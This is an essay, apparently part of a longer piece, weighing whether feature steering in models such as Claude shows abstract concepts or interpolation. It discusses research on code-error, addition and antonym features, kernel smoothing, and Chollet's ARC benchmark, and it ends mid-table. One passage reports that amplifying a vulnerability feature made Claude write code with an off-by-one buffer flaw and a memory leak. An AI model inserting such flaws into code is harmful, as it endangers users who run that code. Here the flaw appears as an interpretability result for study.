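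The vulnerability feature also responds to both insecure code and prose about it. The two share few words, and a programmer would need to understand the code to see that the prose applied to it. Templeton and colleagues observed several features that respond to both concrete examples and abstract discussion of the same concept.

Templeton and colleagues tested one feature by trying to rule out narrower labels. It was active on a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" instead of "right". It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two quite different languages, so it was not specific to Python. It stayed off when "rihgt" appeared in English directions for a walk, so it was not detecting typos in general. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it was not limited to misspellings in code. They concluded that it represents a broad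 variety of errors in code, though they suspect that many other features represent errors too.

An addition feature passed a similar test. It was active on the name of a function called "bar" when the code defined "bar" to add two numbers, and inactive when the code defined it to multiply them. It was also active when "bar" didn't add anything itself but called another function that did. The name was the same in all three cases, so the feature must depend on what the function does.

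This breadth may be unusual, at least among features for code. Some features for Python syntax carried over to Java, which is similar, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The code error feature was the only concrete example Templeton and colleagues had found of a feature that spans many programming languages.

### What happens when researchers change them

Clamping the transit feature to five times its observed maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Like the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, this shows that steering can change the topic. The code experiments are more informative because they change Claude's answer to a question.

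With the code error feature at three times its maximum, Claude predicted that a correct program would produce an error message. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output that a program containing the misspelling "rihgt" would have given without the mistake. When the researchers also added a prompt for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the word spelled correctly. They warn that this last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

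To test the addition feature, researchers asked Claude what a program would print if it multiplied 1 by 2. Claude normally answered 2. With the feature set to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. A feature that only promoted words like "plus" would not obviously lead to the number 3, so steering seems to have changed which operation the model performs. The evidence would be more convincing with larger numbers, because "1 + 2 = 3" is so common in text that the model could produce it without doing much arithmetic.

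Clamping the vulnerability feature to five times its maximum made Claude write a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw. The program also never released the memory. The same feature responds to vulnerabilities in existing code and made the model introduce one into new code, although the prompt contained no mention of security.

Templeton and colleagues also tried ablation, which removes an active feature. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each feature contributed to its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These correspond to steps a person might take to answer the question.

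Most of the features that mattered were not especially active. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as we would expect if the model used each feature only when its concept was relevant. Unlike clamping, this is fairly direct evidence that the model relies on the features in ordinary use. However, Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the most important features mainly represented the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

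The study as a whole has other limits. The researchers looked at only one layer, but they suspect the model may spread a single feature over several, in which case their dictionary would contain only part of it. They also think they probably missed most of the model's features, and the full set may be orders of magnitude larger than what they found. Many features may also represent something narrower than their labels suggest.

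### Antonyms in three languages

Anthropic, explaining its later work on Claude, asked whether there is a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or a core that all languages share. Finding a feature that responds to several languages doesn't fully answer this, because the model could detect a concept in every language and still compute its answers separately in each. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

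The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to imitate what the model's MLPs compute, using a total of 30 million features across all the layers. It let them trace which features influence which others on the way to an answer. They sorted the important features by hand into groups with similar meanings and roles, such as a group for antonyms, and then changed whole groups in the original model. Their experiments therefore show what groups of features do, and any single feature might have had only a small effect by itself.

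The traces suggested that the model handles three things separately: the operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing one part at a time:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
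| Word | Features for heat from an English prompt containing "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Language features from a prompt in another language | An antonym of "small" in that other language |

The first two replacements came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese too. The model combined the new operation with the old word and the old language. If it had learned a separate way of finding opposites for each language, we would expect English features to have no effect in Chinese, or to produce an English word. This result is hard to explain without some representation of antonymy that the three languages share.

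To make the replacement, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength in the synonym prompt. The answer changed only once the features reached about four times that strength. This threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages, which is further evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is beyond the features' ordinary range. The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified trace for each prompt.

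To see how general the sharing was, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and translated them into French and Chinese. If $A$ is the set of features that are active anywhere in a paragraph and $B$ is the set for its translation, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation, and compared this with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for pairs that use different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

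Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse in arithmetic. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one feature responded to a number ending in 6 paired with a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end from its start and likely duration. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model correctly predicted the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

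The model may well have memorised that $6 + 9$ ends in 5, and Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for such sums to a lookup table. But the model uses this fact in a range of situations, including some where nobody has asked it to add anything, and that range looks abstract.

### Planning a rhyme

The same study tested whether Haiku chooses a rhyming word in advance or only when it reaches the end of a line. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

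The researchers then suppressed these features and activated one for "green", intervening at each token, one at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, because the model's original comparison with a starving rabbit did not fit a line ending in "habit".

In 25 other randomly chosen poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One poem began with a silver moon casting its gentle light, and the model originally continued with a line about a peaceful night. With "green" activated, the next line was about a meadow's "verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. With "rabbit" activated, the next line was about the path of a lone white rabbit.

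The features were active several words before the rhyme and led the model to build a suitable sentence around "rabbit", rather than just say the word immediately. But they may represent the word "rabbit" rather than the animal, so the experiment is better evidence of planning than of abstract concepts. One of the published lines ended in "hare" after the researchers activated "rabbit", which is weak evidence that the features carry some meaning.

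Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. These cases show that such mechanisms exist in Claude, but not how much of its ordinary writing depends on them.

### Concept vectors that transfer between languages

Contrastive vectors allow a broader test, because researchers can compute one for any concept they can describe. In principle, they could compute a vector in one language and test whether it works in another. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for detection in *From Stories to Features*, using 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. They had language models write about 2 million short texts in five languages and computed a contrastive vector for each pair.

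When the researchers left one language out of the calculation, the resulting vectors still classified texts in that language almost perfectly, with a median score between 0.997 and 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. A contrastive vector can reflect an accidental difference between the texts, but such a vector would be unlikely to work in a language left out of the calculation. The texts were synthetic and probably quite similar across languages, so real text would be harder to classify. Still, the vectors picked out at least one clear example of every concept in natural conversations or web pages.

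Scherbakov and colleagues also steered three models with these vectors, using ratings adapted from AxBench. With the best settings, the combined scores averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. Such good results across more than a thousand pairs make it less likely that steering works only for a few carefully chosen concepts.

In the 2026 *Science* version of their work, Beaglehole and colleagues report that concept representations transfer between human languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that vectors computed from English steered models in other languages more effectively than vectors computed from those languages themselves. This supports a shared representation, but not a neutral one, since a representation shared equally by every language should be as easy to find from French as from English. The same study found that models processing French, German, Dutch or Mandarin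 passed through a stage close to English before producing words in the target language.

Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku's features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default, partly because the shared features for "large" promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages. A bias towards English is compatible with the abstraction reading. People who learn a concept in their first language can use it in their second, even if they are slower to find the word.

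### Whether the same part meets both conditions

The part of a model that best tracks a concept may not be the part the model uses, and this is the most serious difficulty for the argument. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect. They gave four open models a few examples of a relation and a new word to complete. The examples came in three formats: English, another language (French or Spanish) and English multiple choice.

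They worked with attention heads, the separate components that make up the attention part of each layer. To choose the first set of heads, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, restored each head's usual output, and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer. To choose the second set, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever the format. They added up the first set's outputs to make a "function vector" and the second set's to make a "concept vector".

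The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, and their top fives had no heads in common in any of the four models. The function vectors also depended heavily on prompt format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles.

Both kinds of vector could steer the model. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". The model's first choice was the French translation, and the antonym, "sweet", had a probability of 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points.

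| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | "su", the start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The concept vector had nearly the same effect whichever examples it came from, as an abstract representation of antonymy should. But the attention heads that contributed most to the model's own performance were the ones used to build the function vector, which mixed antonymy with the language and layout of the examples. If this is typical, researchers could steer successfully with a direction that responds to a concept in every format and still be wrong to conclude that the model normally relies on it.

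It is unclear how far the result from Opiełka and colleagues applies to the features in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues compare their antonym features to function vectors, yet those features worked across three languages. This may be because the transcoder separated the operation from the language, whereas a function vector sums everything the chosen heads contribute. Opiełka and colleagues also studied only simple relations and much smaller sets of components, so their result is a reason to check each case rather than a general refutation.

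### Which steps the evidence supports

Some features respond to translations, images and code, which supports the claim that they track more than particular words. Contrastive vectors support the same claim when they work as detectors in a language that was not used to calculate them. Clamping supports a different claim, that changing a feature changes the output, and the antonym replacements are evidence that the change can be quite specific. The best evidence that the model uses these representations in ordinary operation is ablation, as in the question about Kobe Bryant, but it is more limited because it comes from selected examples.

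Abstraction is the simplest explanation of these results, and inferring it is reasonable, especially from the antonym experiment, where a model with no shared representation would have to produce the right word in three languages by coincidence. But a representation can meet Freiesleben's conditions even if it works only for familiar instances of a concept, and abstraction also requires the model to use it for new ones. Opposites of "small", facts about Kobe Bryant and sums like $1 + 2$ are all common in training text, so these experiments don't show that the same features would work as well on problems unlike any the model had seen.

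## The case that steering shows interpolation

On the interpolation reading, steering works because the subjects involved appear often in the training text. The model has learned how text on these subjects continues, and amplifying a feature makes it draw on a different part of what it learned.

### A function from words to continuations

The economist Brad DeLong took this view in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025). He was replying to Scott Cunningham, who had read Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude, including the rhyme experiment, as evidence that language models plan and reason abstractly. DeLong thinks the models are too simple for words like "planning" to be useful, even as metaphors. He prefers to call trained neural networks "extremely flexible interpolation functions", which take a string of words and return its continuation.

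DeLong's argument begins with how little of the possible text any training set contains. He estimates that a twenty-word string has less than a 0.1% chance of having been written before, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate. If a prompt did occur in the training text, the function could return what came next. For any other prompt, it has to interpolate. In *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* (2025), DeLong describes this as averaging the continuations of sequences close to the prompt. The result summarises what people typically write in similar situations.

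In his example, he asked ChatGPT for the archive.org address of a 2008 edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, and it gave him a wrong one. We would expect this mistake from blending, because a mixture of several real addresses looks plausible but doesn't work. But people make similar mistakes when they try to recall an address, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the model has concepts.

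The statistician Cosma Shalizi states a similar view more precisely in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), which describes language models as probability models fitted to a large body of text. A model's output is a sample from the text that would tend to follow the prompt. Most prompts don't appear in the text the model was fitted to, so it has to smooth, which means estimating what follows one context partly from what follows similar contexts. When someone asks for a job application letter, the model draws on hundreds or thousands of letters that other people wrote.

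Shalizi denies that these systems reason or plan. In a 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he called generative AI "information retrieval and synthesis" and said that it generates formulaically. He doesn't mean that entirely as a criticism, since he thinks much of human culture is formulaic too. DeLong republished the talk with warm approval in *CROSSPOST* (2026).

### Kernel smoothing

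Both writers compare language models to kernel smoothing, a method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson introduced independently in 1964. Suppose we know the value $y_i$ of a function at each of several points $x_i$, and we want to guess its value at a new point $q$, the query. Kernel smoothing takes a weighted average of the known values:

$$\hat{y}(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, q)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x_j, q)}$$

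The kernel $K(x_i, q)$ measures how similar $x_i$ is to the query $q$, so more similar points get more weight. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1.

For example, take two training points, one at 1 with the value 0 and one at 4 with the value 1, and let the weights fall as $e^{-\text{distance}}$. A query at 2 is at distance 1 from the first point and distance 2 from the second. The weights are $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the estimate is

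$$\frac{0.37 \times 0 + 0.14 \times 1}{0.37 + 0.14} \approx 0.27$$

If we move the query to 3 and keep the training points and their values the same, the two weights swap and the estimate rises to about 0.73.

Part of a transformer does work this way. In Shalizi's notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, which he began in 2023, he shows that attention is a form of kernel smoothing with the kernel

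$$K(u, v) = e^{\,u \cdot W v}$$

where $W$ is a matrix that the model learns. The activation of the current token supplies the query, and the activations of that token and earlier ones supply the points and their values. A transformer does this many times in parallel at each layer, with a different $W$ each time.

But attention, by its mathematical definition, averages over the tokens in the current prompt, whereas DeLong describes averaging over the training text. His description can't be literally true, because a model doesn't keep its training text. As Shalizi notes, the weights take up much less memory than the text would, so any smoothing over the text must be implicit in them. Transformers also contain MLPs, which don't compute weighted averages of this kind. So calling a whole language model a kernel smoother, as DeLong does in his subtitle, is an analogy, though it may still be a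 good one.

### Steering as a moved query

DeLong applies his picture to prompts. He compares the useful parts of the training text to veins of gold in worthless material, and says that prompt engineering alters the input so that it lands in a vein. The same idea extends to steering. Adding a decoder direction to an activation moves the query, so that different training cases become its neighbours, just as moving the query from 2 to 3 changed the estimate in the example. This would explain how researchers can change what Claude writes so much without changing its weights.

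A slightly larger example shows how the bridge demonstration might work. Each context has two numbers, one for how much it concerns pelicans and one for how much it concerns the bridge. The pelican passages are at $(3, 0)$, the bridge passages at $(0, 3)$ and an ordinary question about pelicans at $(1, 0)$. Steering adds $\alpha$ to the question's second number. The kernel $e^{\,u \cdot v}$ then gives the pelican passages a weight of $e^3$ and the bridge passages a weight of $e^{3\alpha}$.

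| Amount added ($\alpha$) | Share of the weight on bridge passages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.95 |

Weak steering does very little, strong steering makes the model ignore the question, and the interesting mixtures come from a fairly narrow range in between. The attempt to build an Eiffel Tower version of Llama showed much the same pattern. However, language models turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function whatever the scores represent, so a model with a genuine concept of the tower could produce this pattern too.

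François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a richer version of this view. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, he compares a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs" and a prompt to a search query. Each program is an operation that the model can apply to many inputs, such as rephrasing a text in the style of a given poet. The database is continuous, so a slightly different prompt retrieves a slightly different program. In these terms, steering would change which program the model retrieves or mix another program into it.

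In the antonym experiment, features from an English prompt made the model produce a synonym in Chinese. This would be puzzling if the model could only average answers. If it stores operations, finding an opposite and finding a synonym may be two of them, and the researchers replaced one with the other. But an operation that works on many words in three languages is already close to what people mean by an abstraction.

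### What the account predicts

The bridge demonstration is the easiest case for interpolation to explain, because a query near passages about the bridge should return the kind of thing those passages usually mention. Interpolation may also explain why Templeton and colleagues had to push features beyond their observed range. Passages about the bridge differ from questions about pelicans in many ways, and steering a single feature changes only one of them, so it takes a bigger push to bring the query near those passages.

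The averaging account doesn't predict what happens at extreme steering strengths. In the example with points at 1 and 4, every query beyond 4 gives about 0.95, because a weighted average can't leave the range of the values it averages. A model that literally averaged human text should similarly settle into writing about the bridge, but real models tend to break down and repeat a single token. This is less of a problem for DeLong's broader description, since a flexible function fitted to data can behave erratically where it has no data, though that description also makes fewer predictions.

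Contrastive vectors fit the interpolation account well, since adding one should move the query from the neighbourhood of one group of texts towards that of the other. Scherbakov and colleagues got good results across more than a thousand pairs of opposites, as we would expect if this worked for any difference that texts display. If so, an arbitrary difference, such as heavy use of semicolons, should give an equally good steering vector, whereas if steering shows abstraction, natural concepts should give better ones. Comparing the two kinds of vector would therefore be more informative than testing another thousand natural pairs.

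Multilingual features are harder to explain as interpolation. French words mostly follow French words, so a model that grouped contexts by what comes next could keep French and English contexts apart and still predict well. An advocate of interpolation can reply that sharing features lets the model apply what it learned from plentiful English text to languages with less text. Shalizi's account of smoothing allows for this, since he says attention can treat contexts that look different as similar. But the account is equally compatible with keeping the languages apart, so it doesn't predict shared features. Saving space doesn't seem to be the main reason for sharing either, because we might then expect smaller models to share more, and Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

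The same goes for concept vectors that work in a language left out of the calculation, and for the antonym replacements. Once the query has moved to "a synonym of 'small', in Chinese", it is surrounded by familiar text, so a smoother could produce the right word. But smoothing doesn't explain why a change taken from an English prompt leads to the right place in Chinese. That requires the activations to be arranged so that the same step means roughly the same thing in both languages, and smoothing can work without that arrangement.

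The interpolation account does better with cases where generalization is limited. If transfer depends on similarity, it should weaken as cases become less alike, and some Python syntax features did carry over to Java but not to Haskell. Opiełka and colleagues also found that the attention heads that contributed most to their models' answers mixed each relation with the language and layout of the examples, as might happen if a model relied on similarity between prompts. I think these two results are better evidence for interpolation than Golden Gate Claude is, because the abstraction account would predict more uniform behaviour.

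### Where the similarity comes from

The main objection is that a smoother can only work as well as its measure of similarity allows, and language models learn this measure. Shalizi raises the problem himself in his notebook. After sketching a language model that looks for training contexts similar to the current one, he asks what "similar" means for contexts.

A small calculation shows how much the answer matters. We describe each question by two numbers. The first is 1 if the question asks for an opposite and −1 if it asks for a synonym, and the second is 1 for English and −1 for French. The two training cases are an English question about opposites, at $(1, 1)$, and a French question about synonyms, at $(-1, -1)$. The query is a French question about opposites, at $(1, -1)$. We use the attention kernel and change only the matrix $W$.

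| What $W$ takes into account | Weight on the English opposite | Weight on the French synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and language equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Operation only, at double strength | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Language only, at double strength | 0.02 | 0.98 |

All three rows come from the same formula and the same training cases. In the second row, the smoother has in effect learned that finding an opposite is the same task in both languages. In the third, it has learned only to match French with French. Both systems interpolate, but that description leaves out what determines how each will respond to a new question.

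Beaglehole and colleagues found steering directions with the Recursive Feature Machine, which predicts by similarity, much as a kernel smoother does. But the steering direction comes from the matrix that defines similarity, so the method finds a concept by learning which differences between activations to ignore.

Shalizi's views are compatible with much of this. He says that attention implicitly specifies which distinctions make no difference to a model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that neural networks internally use "coarse-grainings", abstractions that keep some features of the data and discard the rest. They add that some may match no human concept, and that researchers may be able to name others without understanding exactly what those abstractions do. So Shalizi mainly disputes that language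 models are reasoning agents, and he can accept that they contain abstractions.

He also objects to the word "just" in "just kernel smoothing". He writes that many capable researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like today's language models. If smoothing alone explained what these models can do, the earlier systems should have done better. Something else must contribute, and obvious candidates include the learned measure of similarity, the MLPs and the scale of training.

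Shalizi also observes that we can transform all the activations and change $W$ to compensate, leaving every prediction the same, which complicates the search for that measure. If $W$ simply gives each number its own weight, for instance, we can double the first number in every activation and divide its weight by four. This changes the lengths of the activations and the angles between them, but not the similarities that the model computes. Real transformers rescale their activations, which rules out some of these transformations. Still, we can't infer how similar two features are in the model's computation from the angle between them unless we also know how later layers use them.

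None of this shows that the learned measure is abstract. It could ignore language for common words like "small" and "large" but not for rarer ones. A model with such a measure would handle the published examples correctly and fail on many others. We would call the measure an abstraction if it ignored language for antonyms in general, including those the model had seen in only one language.

### What would count against interpolation

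If "similar" means whatever the model treats as similar, no result could count against the interpolation view, because any success would show that the model had found a similar case. To make the view testable, its supporters have to choose a measure of similarity before they see the results. They could count shared words, or use influence functions, which estimate how much each training passage contributed to an output. If the view is right, steering should work less well as the closest training cases get less similar by that measure. If a feature worked just as well where no training case was close, that would be strong evidence against the view.

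The two-point example shows why these tests have to go beyond familiar cases. Suppose the true rule is a straight line through the two training points. At 2 and 3, the line gives 0.33 and 0.67, and the smoother gives 0.27 and 0.73. A little noise in the data might hide that difference. At 7, the line gives 2, but the smoother gives only 0.95. A system that outputs 2 there has learned something it could not have learned by averaging.

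Shalizi's notebook has a similar example about strings of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Someone who knows the rule needs to remember only whether the current block's length is odd or even so far. Shalizi argues that a language model, which can look back only a fixed distance, has to approximate the rule with a growing collection of special cases. Researchers could train a model on strings with short blocks and test it on strings with much longer blocks, keeping every string within that distance. Success would suggest that the model had learned the rule, at least in that range. Shalizi says he has no idea what his argument implies in practice.

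A good test for steering would use invented words. A prompt could define several, including a word for "small", its opposite and a synonym, and then ask for the opposite. Researchers could then replace the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. If the model gave the invented synonym, it couldn't have averaged continuations from its training text, because none of them would contain the word. It could still have copied the word from the prompt using attention, so the result would be evidence against DeLong's description, but it wouldn't show that the model does no smoothing at all.

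Chollet said most clearly in advance what would change his mind. In June 2024, interviewed by Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he called language models a "big interpolative memory". He said they retrieved stored programs but did not assemble new ones from parts. He would reconsider if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were new relative to its training data. His ARC puzzles were meant to test this. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unfamiliar rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Chollet doubted that a language model would score 80% within a year.

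Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so the format wasn't new to it. Even so, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 had overcome the basic limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know when they meet a new task. He speculated that it did so by searching through possible chains of reasoning. In a 2025 talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he described a broader shift towards systems that adapt while they work on a problem.

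Chollet still makes the original claim, but he now applies it more narrowly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation he co-founded, still describes models that answer without adapting or reasoning at length as limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval". But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say that reasoning systems can handle tasks somewhat beyond their knowledge if they know the broader subject. They also suspect that practice on similar puzzles inflated some scores. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

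The third version of the benchmark replaced the grids with small interactive games that come with no instructions or stated goal. In March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions by September. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between turns, it reached 99.9% and solved 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person, according to *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化* on the Japanese site ASCII.jp. Chollet's criterion now looks largely met, unless practice on similar games explains most of the improvement.

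DeLong's forecast has also become harder to defend. In April 2025, he thought it highly likely that putting more resources into interpolation would run into limits, and he cited the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4. AI has progressed since then, and has recently made discoveries in mathematics. He could still be right that models interpolate, since nobody had worked out how much a sufficiently fine interpolation could do. In October 2025, in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?* (2025), he still described AI's real advance as prediction in many dimensions that generalises "without interpretable laws".

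Chollet's narrower claim still covers most of the steering experiments, because Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku were not the kind of reasoning systems he exempts. But a reasoning system builds its chains of thought from the same kind of single steps. If each step only interpolates but the whole chain can solve unfamiliar puzzles, then we learn little about what the whole model can't do from finding that a feature takes part in interpolation. To investigate this, researchers could steer a feature, such as one for symmetry, while a reasoning model works on a new puzzle, and check whether steering changes the rule the model infers or only how often it mentions symmetry.

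## The case that abstraction and interpolation are compatible

A model could both abstract and interpolate by turning its input into an abstract representation, then producing an answer by blending what it learned from training cases with similar representations. Whether the two conflict therefore depends on where in the model the interpolation happens.

### Inside and outside the training data

The strict definition of interpolation requires a new point to fall inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

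On paper, most new points fall inside. In spaces of many dimensions, as Balestriero and colleagues showed, almost none do. A short calculation explains why. Suppose each of a point's $d$ coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so that a new point $x$ lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. An average can't exceed everything it averages. If $x$ is inside the hull, at least one training point must therefore extend as far as $x$ does in the direction of $x$. The chance that any given training point extends that far is at most about $e^{-d/2}$, so for $N$ training points

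$$P(x \text{ is in the hull}) \lesssim N e^{-d/2}$$

With 100 dimensions, new points will almost always fall outside unless there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ training points. Real data are less evenly spread, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in standard image datasets. They concluded that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes.

But the number of dimensions depends on the representation. Suppose a network reduces each input to a single number. A new number then falls between the smallest and largest of ten earlier ones with probability 9/11, or about 82%, because it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order and only two are at the ends. This probably helps explain why Bonnasse-Gahot found most test points inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, even though the same points are outside the hull in input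 space.

Reducing an input to what matters is a large part of what people mean by abstraction. So a model may interpolate successfully because it has already abstracted.

### Adding 15 and 2

If a model learns to add from all 121 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 10, the problem 15 + 2 is outside the hull of its training inputs, because 15 is larger than any number in those pairs. But if the model encodes each problem by its sum, the training problems cover every sum from 0 to 20. The sum 17 is inside that range, so the model only has to interpolate in that representation.

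This example makes the two ideas look compatible, but it takes for granted that the model gets from 15 and 2 to 17. Another model might treat every number above 10 as if it were 10:

$$s = \min(a, 10) + \min(b, 10)$$

On the training problems, this formula gives exactly the same results as ordinary addition. The two differ only on larger numbers.

| Problem | Model that encodes $a + b$ | Model that treats large numbers as 10 |
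|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 + 2 | 17 | 12 |
| 15 + 9 | 24 | 19 |

Both models place 15 + 2 within the familiar range of totals and interpolate from there, but one of them is wrong. A third model could encode every problem as the same number, so that every problem fell within its range, and it would be useless. A problem can therefore lie inside the hull of a learned representation even when the model has learned the wrong abstraction, or none.

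Steering can't distinguish the first two models either. If researchers clamped the representation of the total at 17, both models would answer 17, because clamping skips the step that computes the total from the problem. The same limit applies to Golden Gate Claude.

### Prototypes and programs

Chollet argued that language models interpolate, but he didn't deny that they form abstractions. In his workshop slides, *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023), he describes two kinds of abstraction. Prototype-centric abstraction uses a set of typical examples and a way of measuring distance from them. Such a system recognises a face by how close an image is to its prototypes, and it ignores details that the prototypes lack. Program-centric abstraction uses a series of operations that work on any input of the right type, such as a function that sorts a list.

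Chollet calls transformers "a great type 1 abstraction machine", where type 1 is the prototype kind. He thinks they generalize by interpolating between activations, and that this interpolation is how they abstract. In his view, language models in 2023 lacked the other kind of abstraction.

He also treats abstraction as a matter of degree, using addition as his example. A function that only returns 4 for 2 + 2 stores a fact. One that looks up the answer to 2 + $x$ in a long list is already somewhat abstract, he says, because it works for many values of $x$. His fully general function adds any two numbers in binary. It adds the digits without carrying, computes the carries separately, and repeats with the two results until there is nothing left to carry. Given 15 + 2, it goes through 13 + 4, 9 + 8 and 1 + 16 before it reaches 17 + 0, and none of these steps depends on its having been given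 15 before.

A single feature looks much more like a prototype than a program. Its strength depends on how far an activation extends along one direction, which is a kind of closeness. The bridge feature fits this description because it activates more weakly on similar bridges.

A feature can still be part of a program. When Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude's addition feature, the feature seems to have selected the operation, and later layers carried it out. In the antonym experiment, Lindsey and colleagues could replace the operation, the word and the language separately, much as a programmer can change one argument of a function without changing the others. This is closer to program-centric abstraction than anything we can see in a single feature. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 resembles an entry in Chollet's list of stored answers.

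### How much of a word's representation is shared

A representation can also be partly abstract and partly specific to one case. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb. A model could represent the verb by combining what it has learned about "walk" with what it has learned about verbs, or by learning something separate about "walk" as a verb. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each they could find in six English language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

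They averaged a model's activations for each word in each grammatical class, then split every average into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The item effect $\alpha(i)$ is the part that stays the same for word $i$ in both classes, and the class effect $\beta(c)$ is the part that all words in class $c$ share. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is the remainder.

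Suppose an activation were a single number, with "walk" at 3 as a noun and 7 as a verb, and "dream" at 1 as a noun and 3 as a verb. The overall average is 3.5. "Walk" averages 5, and so do the verbs, so each effect is 1.5. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 6.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 7, so the interaction is 0.5.

Houghton and colleagues used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table gives the range across the six models in the deepest layer.

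| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
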